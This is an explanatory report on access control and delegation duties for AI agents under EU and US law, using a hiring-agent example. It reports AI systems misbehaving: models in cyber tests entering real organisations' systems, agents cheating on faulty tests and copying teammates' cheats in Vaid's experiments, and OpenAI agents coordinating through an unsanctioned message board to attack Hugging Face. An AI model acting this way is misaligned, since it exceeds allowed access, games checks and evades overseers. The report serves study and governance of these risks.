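Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four serious failures of access control between July and September 2026. The company tests its models' ability to attack computer systems, and these tests are supposed to stay within simulated networks. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a misconfiguration in a third-party test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between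 Anthropic and a testing partner.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. In August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

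The testers had told the models they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. But the organisations that owned those systems had never agreed to a test, and nothing the testers told the models could change that.

The main lesson for access duties is that somebody has to test whether an environment is closed before relying on it. A tester can check in a minute whether it can reach an outside address. The misunderstanding also suggests that the contract should name which company runs this test. In the hiring example, the vendor might assume that the cloud company blocks unapproved connections, while the cloud company assumes that the vendor has configured the block.

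Anthropic could investigate because it had kept transcripts, but it took about seven months to find the January incident. A plain log of outgoing network connections might have shown sooner which runs had reached the internet, without anyone interpreting what the model wrote. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and hardened sandboxes among the company's later changes.

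These incidents are useful mainly as evidence about the companies, which left a connection open despite having expert staff and a strong interest in keeping the tests closed. They are poor evidence of how often an office agent would break into another company's systems, because the models had orders to attack and no safeguards.

### What the tool supplier is in law

A company that connects an agent to a tool needs to know the supplier's legal role, because that role determines which contract the company needs. The GDPR and the AI Act use different criteria to assign roles, so a supplier can have a role under both, one or neither.

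| Role | Test | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor (GDPR) | It handles personal data for another company, on that company's instructions | A service that transcribes interviews, returns the text and deletes the recording | A written contract with terms that the GDPR prescribes |
| Separate controller (GDPR) | It decides for itself why and how it uses the data | A background-check company that runs its own database | The retailer needs a lawful basis for the disclosure, and the supplier has its own duties to applicants |
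| Component supplier (AI Act) | It supplies something used or integrated in a high-risk system | A firm that licenses a CV-reading module to the vendor | A written agreement with the vendor from December 2027, unless an exemption applies |
| None of these | It receives no personal data and supplies no part of a high-risk system | A public weather service that a delivery agent consults | The service's own terms of use |

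For each use of the data, a supplier acts as either a processor or a controller, and in both cases it may also be a component supplier. The label in the contract does not determine whether it is a processor or a controller. If the transcription service starts training its own model on the interviews without instructions to do so, it becomes a controller for that training.

Where the software runs also affects its author's legal role. If the vendor downloads a CV-reading program and runs it on its own servers, the program's author receives no applicant data and is neither a processor nor a controller. If the author hosts the program and the agent sends CVs to it, the author will usually be a processor.

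The background-check company is probably a separate controller for the search, because it decides which records to hold, how to match names and how long to keep enquiries. It might be a processor for a narrower job, such as phoning former employers with questions that the retailer wrote. A retailer that buys both services from one company therefore needs to treat the two services separately.

### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

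Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement covers AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, whether the system integrates them or only uses them. How much information and help the supplier must give depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the system uses a background-check service, for example, the provider might need to know how often the service confuses two people with the same name, and to be warned before the matching method changes.

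The open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a developer that releases such a model under an open licence still needs an agreement. For other tools and components, the exemption spares volunteers from signing contracts with every company that downloads their code, but it does not reduce the vendor's duties. If an open-source CV reader misreads accented names, the vendor must still deal with the resulting errors, even though the tool's developers have not agreed to help.

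The exemption fits less well if a company runs open-source code as a paid service. Anyone may copy the code, but the agent uses the company's computers and whatever version of the code the company has installed. Arguably the exemption protects the people who published the code but not the company that sells access to it.

Article 25(4) names the system's provider and its supplier, but not the deployer. If the retailer connects a background-check company it chose itself, the vendor may not know about that company, let alone have an agreement with it. The vendor can prevent this by limiting which tools customers may add, or by requiring customers to get the vendor's approval first. Adding a tool can also raise the question of whether the retailer has modified the system.

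Enforcement will probably fall mainly on providers. Although Article 25(4) is addressed to both providers and tool suppliers, Article 2 does not list tool suppliers among the parties to which the Act applies. A supplier that refuses to sign the required agreement may lose a customer, but the provider would be the one selling a high-risk system without it.

### Tools chosen while the agent runs

The rule on written agreements works if the vendor chooses its suppliers before it sells the agent. Some agents can instead search a registry, an online directory of tools, and connect to whatever seems useful. Suppose the hiring agent is ranking an applicant with a degree from a Brazilian university and finds a service in a registry for converting foreign grades. It sends the service her results, receives a converted grade and lowers her ranking. The vendor finished its conformity assessment months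 ago and has never heard of the service. The retailer may reject her before the vendor can ask how the conversion works.

On this argument, Article 25(4) fails because it depends on the vendor having an identified supplier and time to negotiate, and the vendor has neither when an agent picks its own tools. The rule covers services "used" in the system, which describes the grade converter well, so it applies even though the vendor might argue that it covers only parts the vendor chose to build in. The vendor therefore cannot comply unless it restricts the agent's choice of tools in advance.

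The GDPR already creates the same problem, and not only for high-risk agents. A processor must have a contract in place before it handles personal data. If the vendor is itself the retailer's processor, it also needs the retailer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. Neither rule exempts open-source suppliers.

Companies have at least four ways to respond:

- **An approved list** lets the agent choose only among tools that someone has reviewed. IMDA recommends this for servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The vendor can sign agreements with everyone on the list, but it has to repeat the review, because a supplier can change what its tool does without changing the tool's name.
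- **A gateway** is software through which every call must pass. It can remove sensitive data, block unapproved addresses and log the exchange. It cannot tell the vendor how the grade converter works, so it helps with security and data minimisation but does not replace the agreement.
- **Standard terms** could bind suppliers before any agent calls them. A registry might list only suppliers that have accepted a common agreement, and Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms. The difficulty is that a grade converter and a background-check service have to disclose quite different things.
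- **A ban on unknown tools** is the simplest to enforce. It costs the hiring agent little, since it needs only a handful of tools, but it could make a research agent much less useful.

Standard terms are the best answer to the legal argument, because they can create an agreement before the agent chooses a tool. But for high-risk systems, a short list of approved tools seems better for now. It lets the vendor get the specific information it needs from each supplier, and a hiring agent has no pressing reason to discover new tools during a task.

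According to IMDA, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, buys office software from several vendors whose products contain their own agents. Each vendor has tested its agent within its own products, but probably not in every combination with other companies' systems, so MSD confines each agent to its vendor's platform by default. For example, an agent inside a sales program can work with the sales records there but cannot reach MSD's other systems. MSD is also adding a gateway that enforces its policies on each action, and wants it in place before it allows more autonomous agents.

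MSD's containment policy limits how far an error can spread, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes with anything on its own platform. If one vendor's platform holds all of a company's personnel files, confining the agent to that platform does little to protect them.

Singapore's GovTech first banned its coding agents from connecting to outside tool servers and is relaxing the ban in stages. When it introduced the agents in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, and only on lower-risk systems. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a process for approving servers, and had testers attack the controls. In the second phase, developers can connect to approved servers from a sandbox. GovTech began with the design tool Figma and plans to add others, such as the code platform GitLab, according to demand and risk. Access will widen to other agencies' developers, and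 then to contractors.

GovTech's approval process first required developers to set up complex software environments on their own machines. GovTech has since simplified it by using the sandboxes built into the coding tools and, where available, a gateway that an outside company manages. Convenience matters for security because developers who find the approved route too slow may connect tools without telling anyone. IMDA's accounts of MSD and GovTech do not measure how many incidents either design prevented, so they are better evidence that large organisations can run such controls than that the controls work.

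### Whether the tool's owner must agree

An agent with a web browser can use almost any website as a tool, including one whose owner objects. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not permitted in its store. Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

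In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon. As Harvard's JOLT Digest explains, the judge distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation, so Amazon could refuse the assistant access to its computers even if a shopper had let it into her account. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to consider agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute.

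The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the data flow that the court relied on. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, and her browser contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability.

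The ruling covers only hacking law on these facts. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not extend to an agent that runs on its supplier's servers and contacts websites from there, as the hiring agent does. The ruling also has no force in Europe. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be stricter on suppliers, because it also covers anyone who makes a computer do something to enable someone's access, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

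Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had accepted.

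Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. In its request for a rehearing, which MLex (2026) summarises, Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended actions. It also complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has a commercial motive, since it objects that agents bypass the personalised pages it uses to sell things.

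In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects no easy answer. He says that if every website could set legal barriers in its terms, people might have to check whether they had permission before ordinary browsing. But he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that website owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors.

Requiring agents to identify themselves seems easier to justify than letting owners exclude every agent. A shop needs to recognise an agent before it can cap the agent's orders or ask the customer to confirm unusual orders. But identification also makes agents easier to block, so a supplier that expects a ban has a reason to hide its agent.

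While the law remains unsettled, a company that deploys an agent would be wise to get permission from both the customer and the owner of any outside system the agent uses. The customer can consent to the use of her account and data, but only the owner can consent to the use of the system. For a paid business tool, the service contract normally includes the owner's permission. No such contract covers an agent that browses the open web, so the deployer should check each site's terms and stop the agent if the owner objects.

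### Applying the duties to the background check

The background-check company sells access to its service, so the owner's consent is easy to obtain, but the applicants' rights are a bigger problem. Article 10 of the GDPR allows a company to process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. In England, an employer can arrange a basic criminal record check for any job if the applicant agrees, but more detailed checks are available only for certain roles. In France, private employers normally see only the extract called *bulletin n° 3*, which the applicant has to request herself. The same tool call could therefore be lawful for a job in England and unlawful for one in France, so the permission check has to account for the job's location.

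The agent also checks too many people too early. It sends off 20 people's details before anyone has had an interview, although the retailer is filling one job and would normally need to check only the person it chose. A filter like C-Trace's would not reveal this, because each of the 20 requests might contain exactly the three fields a check needs. Someone has to ask whether the agent should make the call at that point in the task.

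The vendor could set the agent's permissions so that the runtime blocks a background check until the recruiter has recorded a conditional job offer and the applicant's agreement to the check. The runtime would then allow one check, for that applicant, with the approved company. If the result was anything other than "clear", the agent would pass the case to the recruiter, who would give the applicant a chance to correct any errors before anyone withdrew the offer. A wrong date of birth could still produce a report about a stranger, but the applicant would find out in time to object.

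## Duties when an agent hands a task to another agent

The background-check service does one fixed job for the hiring agent, which is to take a name, a date of birth and an address and return a report. The scheduling agent has more freedom. It receives eight names and a goal, then chooses whom to write to first, what to say and which times to offer. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance what another company's software may do in its name.

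### Three kinds of hand-off

The two requests can look the same to the hiring agent, because software can call an agent and a database through the same kind of connection. The retailer's duties depend more on whether the receiver chooses its own steps and whether another organisation controls it.

| What passes | Call to a tool | Hand-off inside one company's system | Hand-off to another organisation's agent |
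|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A background check | A supervisor agent has a second agent read the CVs | The scheduling agent arranges interviews |
| Task | A fixed operation | A goal | A goal |
| Data | The fields in the request | Often everything in a shared memory | Whatever the first agent sends, which then leaves the company's control |
| Authority | To carry out this one request | Some of the first agent's permissions | Some of those permissions, often including the power to deal with outsiders |
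| Responsibility | Stays with the company, though the supplier may have its own duties | Stays with the same company | The second organisation takes on duties, and the first keeps its own |

Hand-offs inside one company are the easiest to overlook because no contract or invoice draws attention to them. IMDA warns that agents working together often share context, memory and intermediate results, which makes sensitive data more likely to reach a less secure agent. If a supervisor agent passes its whole conversation to an agent that only converts file formats, the second agent may receive the applicants' background reports, when it needs only a short new instruction and the file to convert.

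When the task goes to another organisation, the number of responsible companies grows. The scheduling firm has to keep the applicants' details secure and tell them that they are dealing with AI. The retailer still has to make sure that it may share those details at all. (Who pays if something goes wrong is a separate question, which depends on contracts and on the law of liability.)

A tool call can also turn into a hand-off without the customer noticing. Suppose the background-check company replaces its database search with an agent that decides which sources to consult. The request and the reply keep the same format, but the retailer now relies on another organisation's agent to choose what to look up about its applicants. The contract should require the company to notify the retailer of such a change.

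### Authority that can only shrink

The second agent should get no permission that the first agent lacks, and none that the task does not need. In symbols:

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ∩ N(t)

P₁ and P₂ are the permissions of the first and second agents, N(t) is the set of permissions that task t needs, and ∩ picks out the permissions that belong to both sets. For the interview scheduling, the rule gives this result:

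| Permission | Does the hiring agent have it? | Does scheduling need it? | Does the scheduling agent get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 400 applications | Yes | No | No |
| Request background checks | Yes | No | No |
| See the interviewers' calendars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the eight applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve a meeting room | No | Yes | No |

The task calls for a room, but the scheduling agent cannot reserve one because the hiring agent has no permission to reserve rooms that it could pass on. Someone at the retailer who has that permission would need to grant it directly. If the scheduling agent then asks a third agent to send reminders, that agent needs only permission to write to the eight applicants. Neither it nor any agent further down the chain gets access to the calendars.

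Software can keep P₂ within P₁ much better than it can limit P₂ to what the task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of technical proposals, describes cryptographic credentials that stop further delegation from adding permissions. But it notes that a model may decide how much authority to pass on. If the hiring agent's model handed over all its permissions, P₂ would still lie within P₁, but the scheduling agent could read 400 applications it had no reason to see. The vendor can avoid this by fixing N(t) for each type of task before the agent runs.

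The rule must also cover requests to agents that have their own permissions. Suppose the hiring agent cannot open salary records, so it asks the retailer's payroll agent what the last shop manager earned. The payroll agent can open those records and will answer if it checks only its own permissions. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the runtime has to check what information the hiring agent is allowed to receive as well as what records the payroll agent is allowed to open.

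Lists of permissions do not limit the total that several agents can spend. Suppose a purchasing agent has £1,000 left in its budget and lets each of two other agents spend up to £1,000. Neither has more authority than the first agent, but together they could spend £2,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a single protocol for checking the authority of people and software. The protocol reserves the money before an agent gets a single-use permission to pay. If it has reserved £700 for one agent, it can reserve at most £300 for the other.

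Splitting a task between agents can also defeat rules about sequences of actions. Suppose a rule forbids an agent that has read customer data from emailing anyone outside the company. One agent reads the data and tells a second agent what it found, and the second agent sends the email. Neither agent has done both, so checking each agent's history separately finds no violation. This is why the framework by Kaptein and colleagues gives its checking software information about the company's other agents.

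A company also has to be able to take authority back. VERA, one proposal in the access-control survey, treats delegations as a network of links. If someone cuts a link, an agent shared by several others keeps its access only while at least one independent line of authorisation remains. If the retailer withdrew the hiring agent's authority, the scheduling agent would lose access to the calendars unless the personnel manager had separately authorised it to see them.

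### Identity and proof of authority

Limits on authority are of little use if nobody can tell which agent is making a request. IMDA advises organisations to give each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity and to tie it to a supervising agent, a person or a department that is accountable for the agent. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. The organisation should also record the capacity in which an agent acts, since the same agent might tidy a shared calendar on its own behalf and later write to an applicant on behalf of a recruiter.

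IMDA's advice that authorisations be non-transferable by default is better read as advice against lending credentials than as a ban on delegation. If the hiring agent gave the scheduling agent its own login, the log would record the scheduling agent's messages to applicants as the hiring agent's, and the retailer could not shut out one agent without shutting out the other. It is safer for the system that controls access to issue the scheduling agent its own narrower credential, which expires when the interviews are booked.

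IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle delegation well. Most assume a single individual with fixed permissions, but an agent may serve two recruiters with different access rights, or create sub-agents that create further sub-agents.

When an agent hands a task to an agent at another company, the receiving company needs proof that it can check for itself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions. The person creates a digital authorisation, and the outside service or agent checks that it is genuine, much as people already let a calendar app read their appointments. According to *Provable Authority*, recent proposals add agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID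 Connect, which are widely used standards for granting access and logging in.

The payments industry has gone furthest in this direction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, so an agent can't reuse consent for a £40 purchase to make a £400 one. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with. These systems would help banks answer the FCA's questions about customers' agents.

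In the hiring example, the scheduling agent had permission to write to the applicant, so a check of its identity and authority would have succeeded and the mistaken job offer would still have been sent. The mistake was in the content of the message, so the retailer could reduce the risk by allowing the agent to send only approved wording with the date and time filled in.

### Subagents and sub-processors

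The law has dealt with chains of delegation for a long time, and two of its models come close to what software agents do.

In agency law, a subagent is someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the work it agreed to do for its principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. English law also generally bars an agent from delegating without permission, though it often implies permission for routine acts that involve no judgement. In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner's agent appointed a subagent in Japan, with the owner's consent, to sell a ship. The subagent bought the ship himself and resold it at a profit, and the Court of Appeal ordered him to hand the profit to the owner.

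Parts of this model fit the hiring example well. The vendor could more easily claim implied permission to delegate scheduling, which is routine, than ranking, which is why the retailer chose its product. The duty of loyalty in *De Bussche* would also matter if the scheduling firm used the retailer's shortlist to recruit for a competitor.

The model fails on the question of who appointed whom. The *Restatement* treats software as an instrument of the people who use it, so on that view the hiring agent cannot appoint anyone. Who made the appointment depends instead on the companies' contracts. If the vendor engaged the scheduling firm, the firm may be the vendor's subagent. If the retailer engaged the firm directly, the retailer has two agents, and the vendor is not normally responsible for the firm. The message from one program to the other is identical in both cases. If the hiring agent found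 the firm on its own in an online directory, it is unclear which company made the appointment, or whether anyone did. Two agents inside the vendor's own system are not principal and subagent, because both belong to one company.

The other model comes from data protection law. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation, either specific or general, before it brings in another processor, usually called a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any new sub-processor and give it a chance to object. The contract with the sub-processor must impose the same data protection obligations as the contract between the controller and the first processor, and the first processor remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

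If the vendor is the retailer's processor and engages the scheduling firm to write to applicants on its behalf, this model fits better than agency law. Under it, the vendor needs permission before the data moves, the scheduling firm takes on the same obligations as the vendor, and the retailer can enforce its contract against one company. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that controllers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available. A trace that records each hand-off would help the retailer keep its list of processors accurate.

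The sub-processor rules cover only personal data, so an agent that lets another agent spend money or change code may pass on a great deal of authority without triggering Article 28. An agent with tools can also pick a new supplier in seconds, which leaves the controller little chance to object. If the scheduling firm kept the applicants' details for other employers' vacancies, it would become a controller for that use, like the transcription service that trains its own model on interviews.

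Neither model restricts what software can do. Even if every contract in the chain were flawless, a scheduling agent could still have access to all 400 applications. The retailer therefore needs narrow credentials to limit access to the data, as well as contracts to settle which company owes what.

### When linked agents count as one system

A vendor that wanted to avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk duties might split its hiring agent into three. One agent would put CVs into a standard format, another would compare them with the job description, and a third would write the shortlist. The vendor might then claim that no single agent makes a hiring decision.

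The claim would rely on Article 6(3) of the Act, which exempts some systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment from the high-risk rules. A system can qualify if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. It cannot qualify if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them.

This strategy would fail under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued on 19 May. The draft treats several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It extends this to agents that interact "through linked actions" if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The three agents would therefore be a single high-risk system, even though converting file formats would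 be exempt on its own.

There is an exception for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and do not shape or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The law firm Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission still presents them as a draft on its website. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned, and that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Companies should check for a final version before they rely on the exception, because the wording could change.

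#### The scheduling agent

The draft gives the example of a system that schedules job interviews. It compares calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and lets candidates ask for arrangements such as a sign language interpreter. The Commission considers this a narrow procedural task because the system does not contribute to the choice of candidates. The scheduling agent in the hiring example does much the same work. It starts after the recruiter has approved the shortlist, comes from a different company, and could work just as well with a list that a person had written.

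Another paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and does not expressly require the system to influence anyone's chances. On a literal reading, the scheduling software would be exempt if a recruiter started it and high-risk if the hiring agent did, although the applicants would receive the same messages. The paragraph also refers to an earlier passage on a different subject, so the drafting seems unfinished. The better reading is that linked agents lose the exemption only if they serve a high-risk purpose together, because the one-system rule includes that condition. Until the Commission confirms this, the scheduling firm could face the full high-risk duties from December 2027.

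The result also depends on what the scheduling agent does with the answers it receives:

- If it drops applicants who do not reply within 24 hours, it is helping to decide who gets an interview.
- If it tells the hiring agent who asked for an interpreter, and the hiring agent uses that information in a later ranking, it is feeding the assessment. The retailer may also be discriminating against disabled applicants.
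- If it scores applicants on how quickly and politely they respond, it is profiling them, and the exemption is unavailable.

In the safest design, the scheduling agent returns only the agreed times to the hiring agent and sends requests for interpreters straight to a person at the retailer.

The same problem could affect a tool that checks whether an applicant holds a professional qualification. The European Commission treats such a tool as exempt if it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves any follow-up to staff. If the hiring agent automatically gave a low rank to everyone marked "not confirmed", the exemption would be much harder to defend.

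Under the draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Adding a human approval between two agents therefore does not by itself make them separate systems. The recruiter's approval helps the scheduling firm only because it marks when the selection is complete.

Under the draft, a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The retailer can check that entry before it connects the two agents. The draft does not specify who counts as the provider of a combined system if the retailer links products from two companies that have never dealt with each other. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may resolve this.

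### How agents influence one another

Permissions and legal categories help people approve each agent and each link between agents, but agents that behave well alone may still cause problems together. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both agents follow their instructions, but the customer gets contradictory answers. IMDA also warns that different companies' pricing agents might observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones, without any hand-off or agreement.

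#### Vaid's experiments on cheating

The most detailed evidence comes from 17 experiments with six commercial models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected the code.

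The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
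| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

This model cheated almost every time once it saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, but a company that tested it by itself would have found a modest problem and might have approved it.

In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. This routine description of the check apparently undermined an explicit rule. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

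Vaid finds some support for two plausible explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, since they copied the same cheat less often when he changed only the label. They may also be learning a method that works from the record, which would explain why many copied a rejected cheat. If the second explanation is even partly right, rejecting bad work but leaving it where other agents can read it will not be enough to stop the spread. Vaid did not test whether removing it would.

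He also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. He set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. No submission carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not always spread.

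How often agents cheated also depended on what was passed from one task to the next. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Companies therefore have another reason, besides protecting personal data, to pass on short notes instead of whole conversations.

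The results differ a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a buyer should not assume that one developer's models are always safer.

The results are good evidence that evaluating an agent alone can badly underestimate how much it will cheat in a group. However, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. So the results do not show how often cheating starts in ordinary offices, or whether agents would copy a teammate that skipped a background check or ranked people unfairly.

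#### The Hugging Face break-in

Vaid gave the agents in his experiments a shared record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents made contact with each other even though the company had meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at the evaluator METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that led to California's lawsuit.

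Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, much as Vaid's agents had a test that no honest solution could pass. A company can respond by giving its agents an acceptable way to report that they cannot finish a task, and by checking that they use it. The incident is weaker evidence about office agents in general, because these agents were taking part in a hacking test and at least one was an unusually persistent internal model.

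Nobody at OpenAI had approved the message board, so a list of approved hand-offs would not have included it. A company therefore has to check the contact it set up between agents and look for any other contact between them.

#### Approving the group

Approving agents individually is still useful because it can establish that each agent has sensible permissions and does its own job competently. Narrow permissions also limit the damage if a group of agents goes wrong. But an agent may cheat on a test without exceeding its permissions. Vaid's agents broke their instructions using the tools he had given them for legitimate work, such as writing files and submitting code.

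Vaid recommends testing models when they can see other agents' graded work. He also suggests that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before then. In one experiment without such labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

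For the retailer, this means testing the hiring agent and the scheduling agent together before either deals with real applicants. The testers could use invented applicants and plant a mistake in the shared notes, such as a record of the scheduling agent sending a job offer instead of an invitation and the system marking the task as complete. If the scheduling agent then sends offers to other invented applicants, the retailer will have found a fault that neither company would have found by testing its own agent alone.

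## When a change makes an agent a new system in EU law

Results from testing the hiring agent and the scheduling agent together may no longer hold if the vendor later replaces the model, adds a tool or rewrites the instructions. These changes can also make the vendor's legal paperwork out of date. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under the Act, a system that later undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

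Hiring agents come under these rules on 2 December 2027. Suppose the vendor first sells its agent in 2028, after assessing it. (An agent already on the market by then faces the separate question of whether its design has changed significantly, and there may be no earlier assessment to compare it with.)

### The definition, clause by clause

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification meets all four of these conditions:

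- It is a change to an AI system.
- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The word "system" covers more than the model. A new paragraph of instructions can therefore qualify even if the model stays the same.

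The condition about timing is hard to apply when vendors test new versions on real customers, as they often do. Suppose the vendor sends one vacancy in twenty to an updated agent. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions under a regulated procedure, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The vendor's trial involves real applicants for real jobs, so the vendor would be unwise to rely on the research exemption.

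Whether the provider foresaw a change depends on a document the provider wrote. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, but the vendor of a hiring agent does its own conformity assessment. Schnurr describes the breadth of that assessment as a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses many possible changes at the start does more work before the sale and less afterwards.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the vendor might document that it will update the agent every month from recruiters' decisions and test each update on a fixed set of 2,000 applications. The updated agent must agree with expert recruiters at least 90% of the time and shortlist women at no less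 than 95% of the rate for men. An update that scores 92% and 97% stays within the plan, but one that scores 94% and 88% falls outside it because it fails the second test, even though it agrees with the experts more often.

Replacing the model is not learning by the system, so the vendor would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned" in the definition. The definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be, but an authority would have good reason to reject a plan to use "any suitable future model", because the vendor would have foreseen a replacement without assessing anything about it.

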